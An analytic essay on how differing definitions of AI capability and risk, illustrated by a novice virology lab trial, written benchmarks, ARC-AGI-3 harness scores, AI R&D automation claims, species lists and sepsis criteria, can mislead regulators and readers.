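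*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the 153-person laboratory trial that Musheno cites. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, people with very little laboratory experience worked on five tasks that modelled parts of making a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to the internet and to leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the companies' safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet. The main endpoint was completing all three core tasks. Four people with AI (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent) did so.

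The AI group had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks and tended to get further through the intermediate steps, so the trial doesn't show that the models were useless. However, none of these differences in success rate was significant in the full sample. Hong and colleagues later pooled the data and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which ranges from a modest reduction to a substantial improvement.

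So few people finished the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the 6.6 percent rate they observed without AI, they had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised success to about 12 percent. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so it didn't measure how AI would affect a complete project.

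The trial's participants had access to o3, so the age of the models doesn't explain why the quiz and the trial disagree. But it limits what both results show about current models. GPT-5 arrived only about two weeks before the trial ended. *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, a 2026 Hindustan Times article, reports that the latest models scored between 55 and 61 percent on the virology test, similar to teams of leading virologists.

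### Novices on written tests

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) helps explain the gap with written tests of novices. Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds alternated between using the internet alone and using it with several models. On the virology test, they averaged 5.1 percent without AI and 27.7 percent with it, above the experts' average of about 22 percent.

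| Test | Who did the work | Result with AI | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology quiz | o3 alone | 43.8% | 22.1% for virologists with the internet |
| Virology quiz | Novices | 27.7% | 5.1% for novices with the internet |
| Laboratory trial | Novices | 5.2% | 6.6% for novices with the internet |

On most of the tests, the best model did better alone than the novices did with AI, so the novices didn't get everything they could from the models. The main remaining difference between the two studies is that one tested choosing answers and the other tested working in a laboratory, although they also had different participants, tasks and time limits.

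Low statistical power doesn't fully explain that difference. AI made novices more than five times as successful on the quiz, while Hong and colleagues' confidence interval for the main laboratory endpoint has an upper limit of 2.62 times. But the quiz's all-or-nothing scoring also affects this comparison. If every question had five statements, the novices' scores would imply that they judged about 55 percent of statements correctly without AI and 77 percent with it, a 1.4-fold improvement. The match with the pooled laboratory estimate is a coincidence, but the calculation shows how much a scoring rule can affect the apparent size of uplift.

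Written tests also disagree with one another. Novices with AI scored higher than the experts on a test about human pathogens (41 percent to 31) but lower on a molecular biology test (25 percent to 33). AI gave no clear advantage on a long virology design task, probably because Zhang and colleagues had given all the participants the most important scientific paper. Whether a company found that AI could raise novices above expert level would depend on which written test it chose.

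Two companies may use different questions for a test with the same name. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's report on its own model, describes the virology test as having 279 questions but excludes the 172 that require images, so its score covers only 107. It also cautions that the test measures relevant knowledge, not the ability to carry out a biological attack from start to finish.

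### What the disagreement means

Hong and colleagues suggest that benchmarks may overestimate how much AI helps novices because experts write the questions in technical language. A novice may not be able to ask a precise question or notice a bad answer, as an expert can. Participants may also have used the models poorly. For example, 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image. Using the models more did not predict success on the one task where Hong and colleagues could examine this, so practice alone might not solve the problem.

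Under the test used earlier for species definitions, the disagreement doesn't justify recognising two constructs if everyone would accept novices' laboratory results as decisive. But neither study measured what trained virologists could do with AI, and they might use the same answers much more effectively than novices.

The results also don't show that the virology quiz ranks models incorrectly. Participants in the trial could switch between models from three companies, so the main result doesn't show which model helped most. The quiz might greatly overstate how much every model helps novices but still rank the models correctly. In that case, an institute could use it to track progress, but a company would need laboratory evidence to set its threshold.

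To check the ranking, researchers would have to give each model to a separate group of people. If 5 percent of people succeeded with one model and 10 percent with another, each group would need about 430 people for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. A trial that large could take so long that newer models would replace the ones it tested.

One of the trial's researchers discusses this problem in a post for METR (2026). Companies released four new leading models during the trial. The post recommends running such trials about twice a year and using the results to check the quicker benchmarks that companies can apply to each new model. This would work best if the relationship between benchmark scores and laboratory uplift stayed steady from one trial to the next. If companies began training models to do well on the benchmarks, scores could rise without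 novices doing any better.

No published laboratory trial seems to have tested novices with models from 2026. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review from September 2026, still describes the laboratory evidence as mixed and relies on the 153-person trial. It also reports that two earlier studies of written attack plans found no significant effect of AI. Those studies used older models, but they are another reason not to assume that written tests always show large uplift.

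A new trial could still change estimates of the danger. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters said they would associate a fivefold increase in novices' success with AI, if a repeat of the trial found one, with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. So they treated laboratory uplift as important evidence of danger, but didn't expect the danger to rise in proportion to it.

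### A general factor in AI capabilities

The quiz and the trial are only two tests, and supporters of a common definition can point out that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on many others, even in different subjects. This could mean that a single general ability explains much of the difference between models.

The Epoch Capabilities Index starts from this idea. Epoch AI combines results from many models and benchmarks using item response theory, a method from educational testing. In a common version, the expected score is

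score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. Statisticians estimate all three from the scores. Two models can then have a place on the same scale even if they took different benchmarks, as long as other results connect those benchmarks.

The formula gives each model only one ability, so it can't show whether there are several. Researchers look for several with factor analysis or similar methods, trying to explain many correlated scores by a few underlying factors. The ADeLe Team, which promotes a different approach, notes that three such studies of language models found different numbers of factors. In 2023, David Ilic found one general factor, while Ryan Burnell and colleagues found three, which they called reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. Greg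 Burnham of Epoch found two in 2025.

These results depend on which models and tests the researchers include. Factor analysis detects only abilities on which the models differ, so the ability to design a new pathogen won't appear as a factor while no model has it, or once every model does. A company that relied on factors found in earlier models could therefore miss a new danger. As with perplexity, correlations across old and new models may also mainly reflect general progress over time, and be of little use for comparing two models released in the same month.

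The ADeLe Team also argues that it is inconsistent to say that models have only one to three underlying abilities while also calling their abilities "jagged", meaning strong on some tasks and surprisingly weak on others. This objection isn't decisive, because tasks that are hard for one model might be hard for all of them. One factor could then explain most of the differences between models, even if each model's performance varied greatly between tasks. For example, every model might do much better at answering virology questions than at guiding a novice through laboratory work. A single scale would still rank the models correctly, but people would need a separate threshold for each task.

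### ADeLe's eighteen abilities

ADeLe (AI evaluation with Demand Levels) starts with a list of abilities instead of inferring them from scores. Its first version has 18, including reasoning, attention and knowledge of different sciences. Evaluators rate how much of each ability a question demands, using rubrics that experts helped write. They then measure how a model's success changes as each demand increases and combine the results into a profile of the model. By comparing that profile with the demands of a new question, they can estimate whether the model will answer correctly.

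The ADeLe Team tested these predictions on 15 models. One measure was the chance that the method would assign a higher probability of success to a question the model answered correctly than to one it got wrong. Guessing at random would score 0.5 and a perfect method would score 1. The scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.85 on kinds of tasks that weren't used to build the predictions. The method is useful but still makes many errors, and the models tested, which included GPT-4o and o1, are now old.

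The rubrics also help researchers find out what a benchmark measures. When the ADeLe Team compared what 14 benchmarks were meant to measure with what they actually measured, the best benchmark had a validity score of 40 percent and nine scored zero. These scores depend on the team's own categories, so some benchmarks might score higher with a different list. But they show how two tests of "reasoning" could disagree because one of them mostly requires specialist knowledge.

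ADeLe could give several users a common set of measurements, and each could look at the abilities relevant to its decision. People still had to choose which 18 abilities to include, though the ADeLe Team thinks the initial list matters less than whether it leads to good predictions. The method also predicts what a model can answer, not what a novice can do with the answer. To use it for a biology threshold, someone would first have to connect the ability profiles with results from people working in laboratories.

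### Realist and pluralist views of intelligence

Researchers can agree on all these correlations and still disagree about what they mean. In *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025) trace some disputes about AI to two views of intelligence, which they call intelligence realism and intelligence pluralism. Realists see intelligence as a single capacity that systems have to different degrees, while pluralists see it as several capacities that depend on their context and don't fit on one scale. "Realism" is narrower here than in the species debate, where Kitcher and Dupré could be realists and still accept many real groupings.

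A realist would see a general factor as evidence of a shared underlying ability, and might regard weak laboratory results as a gap that better models will close. Pachocki's proposal to track intelligence by perplexity fits this view fairly well. A pluralist would say that the factor may reflect the tests researchers chose and the similar ways companies train their models. On that view, a model's success on a quiz is no general reason to expect it to coach a novice well, because coaching may depend on different skills.

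Oldenburg and colleagues argue that these views also affect policy. Realists tend to favour rules based on general capabilities, while pluralists prefer rules for particular uses. Oldenburg and colleagues cite the European Union's AI Act as an example of the pluralist approach because it classifies many risks by how people use a system. But the Act also has rules for general-purpose models, so legislators evidently can use both approaches. Oldenburg and colleagues also acknowledge that someone can believe in a universal form of intelligence and still use separate tests because nobody yet has a good universal test.

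Repeating the laboratory trial with newer models would provide some evidence about which view is more useful for biology. If novices' success rose along with the models' quiz scores, that would support using a common scale, at least for ranking. If quiz scores kept rising but laboratory results barely changed, the pluralists would have a stronger case. Neither result would settle what intelligence is, because two separate skills can improve together when companies train models for both, and a single underlying ability can fail to help novices who don't know how to use it.

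## Whether several definitions cause misunderstanding

People who use different definitions for good reasons can still mislead one another. A legislator might read a company's finding of "low uplift" as a claim about novices when the company had tested experts, and then relax a rule meant to keep novices from building weapons. If the problem is that two definitions of uplift exist, the remedy is to adopt one, but if the company merely failed to say which one it used, a clear label would be enough. We can tell which problem it is by asking whether anyone would still be worse off if every author had printed the full definition beside the finding. Biologists and doctors have more experience of this problem than AI evaluators do, because they have worked with rival definitions for decades.

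### Species counts and conservation lists

Laws often protect animals and plants species by species, so a new definition of species can change what gets protection. *The impact of species concept on biodiversity studies* (Agapow, Bininda-Emonds and colleagues, 2004) collected cases in which biologists had classified the same organisms under both a phylogenetic species concept and another concept. Classifications under the phylogenetic concept had 48 percent more species, with smaller populations and ranges.

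If taxonomists reclassify 100 species as 148, the average population of a species falls by about a third. Suppose 800 birds live on one island and 400 on another, and a law protects any species with fewer than 500 members. The law doesn't protect the birds if they count as one species, but if taxonomists split them by island, it protects the smaller population even though the number of birds hasn't changed.

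The 48 percent figure may overstate what would happen if biologists reclassified everything, because they are probably more likely to re-examine a group when they already suspect it contains several species.

A label would help a researcher comparing an old survey with a new one see that some of the newly endangered species came from a change of definition. It would be less useful to the agency responsible for the birds, which has to decide whether the 400 on the smaller island qualify. If every species cost the same to protect, a budget that covered all 100 would cover only about two-thirds of the 148. The real increase in cost might be smaller, since neighbouring species can share a reserve, but someone would still have to choose which classification the law follows. Declaring a definition doesn't remove the difficulty of deciding what to conserve, which Agapow and colleagues list among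 the consequences.

In 2017 Stephen Garnett and Les Christidis called in the journal *Nature* for central governance of species lists. *Taxonomy based on science is necessary for global conservation* (Thomson, Pyle and colleagues, 2018) opposed the proposal. The reply, *Science-based taxonomy still needs better governance* (Garnett and Christidis, 2018), suggests that the two sides partly misunderstood each other. Garnett and Christidis deny confusing taxonomy, which concerns the groups that biologists recognise, with nomenclature, the rules for naming those groups. They also deny wanting to stop anyone from publishing, and say they want a process for testing proposed classifications before people accept them.

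Supporters of a single list have since tried to limit its users' influence over it. *Principles for creating a single authoritative list of the world's species* (2020) recommends keeping decisions about the list independent of politics and money, and warns that other users may not accept a list designed for conservation. *Widespread support for a global species list with a formal governance system* (2023) reports surprisingly high agreement that such a list is needed, based on a worldwide survey of taxonomists, other scientists and people who use their work. People can agree to use one list without agreeing on one concept of species, which is close to what Dupré proposed. An ecologist who rejects an entry can still look it up to learn what others mean by the name.

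Labels can also fail because people misunderstand what they are labelling. Hey's *Failure of modern species concepts* counts more than 20 species "concepts" in use and asks whether the word "concept" caused some of the confusion. Biologists came to use it for their criteria for detecting species as well as their ideas of what a species is. Two biologists who use different "concepts" may therefore agree about what a species is and disagree only about what counts as evidence for one. De Queiroz thought this was true of most of them.

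People sometimes use a word differently without noticing. In 2004 Karola Stotz, Paul Griffiths and Rob Knight gave a questionnaire to biologists at the University of Sydney and found tentative support for some of the differences they had expected between fields in how biologists think about genes. A cell can cut and join the RNA copied from one stretch of DNA in several ways to make several proteins. One biologist might call that stretch a single gene, while another might count a gene for each protein. If both publish only a total, readers can't tell whether they disagree about the DNA or about the word. But the questionnaire was about how biologists think about genes, so its results don't show that these differences led anyone to a wrong conclusion. Stating the counting rule would probably prevent most such errors, because either biologist could then recount from the same DNA.

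### Sepsis criteria applied to the same patients

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors have no definitive test for it, as *Sepsis in silico* explains, so they rely on combinations of signs and measurements. Derek Angus and colleagues argued in 2016 that the best combination depends on whether it is used for clinical care, research, surveillance or quality improvement. They proposed judging each combination by properties such as reliability, timeliness and the burden of measurement, weighted differently for each use. For instance, a doctor at the bedside needs an answer quickly and can accept some false alarms. Someone tracking sepsis across a country can wait months, but needs criteria that work on ordinary records and stay the same from year to year.

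*Discharge diagnoses versus medical record review in the identification of community-acquired sepsis* shows how much the choice of definition can matter. The researchers looked for severe sepsis in 379 hospital stays for serious infection. They treated a review of the medical records as the standard and compared it with earlier criteria by Angus and colleagues, which use the diagnoses that hospitals record at discharge.

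| | Severe sepsis on record review | No severe sepsis on record review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe sepsis by discharge diagnoses | 52 | 37 | 89 |
| No severe sepsis by discharge diagnoses | 70 | 220 | 290 |
| Total | 122 | 257 | 379 |

One method found severe sepsis in 32 percent of stays and the other in 23 percent. The two methods classified 107 stays differently, more than a quarter of the total. The percentages look closer than that because mistakes in opposite directions partly cancel out.

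If the record review is right, a health agency that used discharge diagnoses would underestimate the number of cases by 27 percent. It could still follow the trend, provided that hospitals kept missing about the same share. A hospital that used the diagnoses to find these patients and review their care would miss 57 percent of them. Even if both users knew exactly which criteria they had, the definition would still be unsuitable for the hospital. Labeling it would help only by showing the hospital that it should choose another.

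Definitions also affect reported death rates. The early-1990s definition of sepsis required a suspected infection and signs of widespread inflammation. The 2016 definition, Sepsis-3, requires life-threatening organ dysfunction. Suppose 400 patients in a hospital meet the older definition and 40 of them die, while 200 of the same patients meet the newer one and 36 of those die. If the hospital switches to the newer definition, its reported death rate rises from 10 to 18 percent, even though its treatment has not changed. In this case, labeling each rate with its definition would prevent the misunderstanding, because readers would see that the definition had changed and would not blame the hospital.

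Doctors can also use a definition for a task it wasn't made for. *Getting a consensus*, a discussion of Sepsis-3 in middle-income countries, raises the concern that the definition's more specific criteria may miss critically ill patients at the bedside and in quality programmes. It also warns that clinicians may confuse defining sepsis with screening for infection, for which the older signs of inflammation remain useful. For these readers, a label would need to include the purpose of the criteria as well as the name "Sepsis-3".

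Researchers who use criteria for the same purpose should still share them, because they can then compare their trials and they lose little. *Different patient case mix by applying the 2003 SCCM/ESICM/ACCP/ATS/SIS sepsis definitions* cites a comparison of sepsis trials before and after a consensus conference published the first common definition in 1992. Of the earlier trials, 11 percent used standard criteria for admitting patients, compared with 65 percent of those from 1993 to 2001. But when another conference produced a more complex definition in 2003, many researchers kept using the old one, so the attempt to improve the shared definition left the field with two.

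Studies can use the same well-known name for different definitions. *Multinational trends in sepsis mortality between 1985 and 2019* also uses the "Angus definition", but applies only half of it. The original requires both an infection and organ dysfunction, whereas this study counted any death certificate that listed an infection and assumed that organ dysfunction had contributed. The paper states this openly, but someone who matched the two studies by name would still be comparing a strict rule with a much looser one.

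### GPT-6 Astra's two scores on one day

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that a model has to learn without instructions. The score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with people. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, published two scores for it, 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent. Each score came from a different harness, which is the software that connects a model to a test and controls what the model remembers. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results at each level of reasoning effort, four of which appear here.

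| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In the standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. OpenAI's features also preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. Astra did far better with these features at no reasoning effort than without them at maximum effort.

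According to ARC Prize, the two harnesses measure different things. The standard one compares models under the same minimal conditions, and the other shows how well a model performs with the features its developer built for it. An institute tracking progress would mainly want the first score. For a company judging what customers could do with Astra, the second score of 99.9 percent is the better guide, because customers can use the same features. OpenAI had made a similar argument in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It pointed out that its own products already use these settings, which raised the score of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol from 13.3 to 38.3 percent on the public games.

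The trouble came from how people reported the scores. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 99.9 percent in its opening paragraphs and mentions the harness only in a footnote. A table further down lists this score beside 7.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, which came from the standard harness. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, this mixed comparison spread widely, and TNW admits that it also published the figures without the caveat. Astra's score was nearly 13 times Sol's in the mixed comparison and 8 times Sol's when both used the standard harness, so the error exaggerated an improvement that was still very large.

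Other writers avoided the mistake on the same day. Buntz (2026) put both results in the headline, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, and the software developer Simon Willison explained why they differed. ARC Prize had published everything they needed. Most of the confusion would therefore have disappeared if OpenAI had named the harness beside each score. Naming the harness would not have supplied Sol's missing score, though, and the 38.3 percent from July can't be used instead, because it came from the public games and the 7.8 percent did not. ARC Prize now plans to report results from both harnesses.

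Everyone used the same test, ARC-AGI-3, and its scoring rule, but a difference in set-up still produced two results far enough apart to mislead people. A common definition of a dangerous capability would allow the same misunderstanding unless it also specified the set-up or required companies to state theirs.

OpenAI also changed some figures after the launch. TNW cites a Fortune investigation that found five altered metrics in archived copies of the announcement. One was Sol's score on a test of recent software flaws, which rose from 5.5 to 11.5 percent because the new score used a level of reasoning effort that OpenAI doesn't sell. The higher score is a reasonable estimate of what the model can do, while the lower one describes what customers could buy. The change made Astra's lead look smaller, so it was hardly self-serving, but a reader who saw only the new number could not have known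 what it measured. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI suggested to Fortune that companies say what changed whenever they revise a published score.

### A "research intern" and work that Claude "leads"

Three days after releasing Astra, OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had built an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses the term for a system that can do clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'* quotes Sam Altman's October 2025 wording of the goal, an "intern-level AI research assistant". That phrase doesn't specify any tasks, duration or success rate. An outsider checking the claim would want to know whether OpenAI chose the fuller definition before or after it saw the results.

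The fuller definition also leaves out how often the system has to succeed. A model that completed one in ten of these tasks and one that completed nine in ten could both, in some sense, carry out research tasks. OpenAI reports that success rates generally rose between January and July, but that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. This is consistent with the claim, because the definition allows for human direction, but it means that "intern" covers a system that still needs a lot of help with a day's work.

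OpenAI also reported that its research organisation used 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, this ratio measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. Eight hours an agent spends on a failed experiment count as much as eight hours on a successful one.

On 17 September Anthropic announced that its Claude models "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that the word comes from Epoch AI's six-level scale. At level 3, AI "collaborates", doing large pieces of work under close human direction. At level 4 it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Level 5 is full autonomy, which Anthropic had not reached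 in any area it measured.

In ordinary English, someone who leads research decides what to study. At level 4, a person can still make that decision. At level 5, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, a system would identify the problem and work out what to do about it by itself.

Some press reports kept this distinction better than others. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, put the verb in quotation marks. In Bloomberg's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary wrote that Claude drives the work and "also" collaborates with staff on about 90 percent of it. A reader could add the two shares and get 116 percent, but the 26 percent at level 4 is part of the more than 90 percent at level 3 or above. Anthropic had used a published scale with defined levels, and the numbers still became confusing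 when a journalist summarized them. Taylor and Vickers would expect this, since they think readers understand a familiar word in their own way whatever definition comes with it.

People could also be misled by comparing the two companies' claims, because OpenAI's is about what a system can do, while Anthropic's is about how much of Anthropic's work Claude does at a given level. The company with the more capable system could have the lower share because it was more careful about handing over work. The share also depends on the unit of work. If Claude leads 26 of 100 tasks, and each of those takes one hour while each of the others takes five, it leads 26 percent of the tasks, but those tasks account for less than 7 percent of the hours.

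OpenAI and Anthropic both drew on an outside project by Epoch AI, which divides AI research and development into six categories and more than sixty tasks, and rates from 0 to 5 how far current AI systems automate each one. OpenAI used the categories to sort its agents' output, and found that high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of it. Anthropic used the automation levels. Although each company said what it had borrowed, outsiders still can't compare their results. If both rated the same tasks on the same scale, outsiders could see where the ratings differed. OpenAI says it wants the field to move towards shared standards of measurement. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic has acknowledged that no standard method exists yet and that using AI to judge AI's work carries risks.

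Labels could prevent most of the misquotation here, but they could not make the figures comparable. This would matter if a legislator set a limit of, say, 25 percent of research work "led" by AI. Anthropic would be over the limit by its own published figure, but a regulator could not tell from OpenAI's announcement whether OpenAI was over it too.

### Disagreements that labels would not settle

An evaluator can reject a company's argument without misunderstanding it. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report concluded that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models. METR (2026) reviewed this conclusion and agreed with it, but probably would have disagreed based only on the evidence in the original report. It was persuaded partly by later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

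METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also objects that Anthropic's argument is too narrow, because it overlooks how AI could contribute to the same danger by greatly speeding up research before automating it completely. METR had no complaint about how Anthropic presented the evidence. It understood the claim but wanted an answer to a broader question. A clearer definition in Anthropic's report would have made this disagreement easier to see but would not have ended it, because the two organisations differed over which changes in research are dangerous enough to consider.

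A count of how often evaluators misread each other's thresholds would have to exclude such a dispute, even though it can look from the outside like a misunderstanding caused by rival definitions. Better evidence would be a case in which an official acted on a company's verdict but would have acted differently after reading the company's definition.

### When the author of a definition has a stake in the result

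In the cases above, biologists and doctors mostly misled one another by accident. They can still have a stake in the definition. A conservationist may want a rare population to count as a species, and a hospital may look better under one definition of sepsis than another. But an AI company has a more direct stake, because it often grades its own model, writes the headline and profits if customers are impressed.

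The comparison with biology and medicine is good evidence that a shared word can confuse competent people who have no wish to deceive, and there is little reason to think that AI evaluators are immune. But it is poor evidence of how often companies will choose a definition because it makes them look good, or of how well voluntary labelling will restrain them. Medicine also differs from AI evaluation because doctors can check a definition against what later happens to their patients, while nobody can check a threshold for catastrophic harm this way unless the catastrophe happens.

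A company with a stake in the result can also state its definition and still benefit from the confusion. OpenAI disclosed Astra's harness, which TNW notes used documented features available to any developer, but far more people read an opening paragraph than a footnote to a table. OpenAI would have satisfied a rule requiring companies to disclose their methods, but not one requiring test conditions to appear wherever the score does. It disclosed less about an internal test of how often the model makes things up. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford, quoted by TNW, found that the technical document accompanying Astra didn't give the number of items in that test.

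The proposed global species list deals with the same conflict by separating those who pay for the list from those who decide what goes on it. Anthropic has moved in this direction by adopting a scale it didn't write, and it plans to have independent evaluators monitor key metrics. An outside evaluator could rate a sample of the same work records without seeing Claude's ratings, then publish how often the two agreed. That would show whether Anthropic applies the scale fairly. Other companies would still have to use the scale before anyone could compare them.
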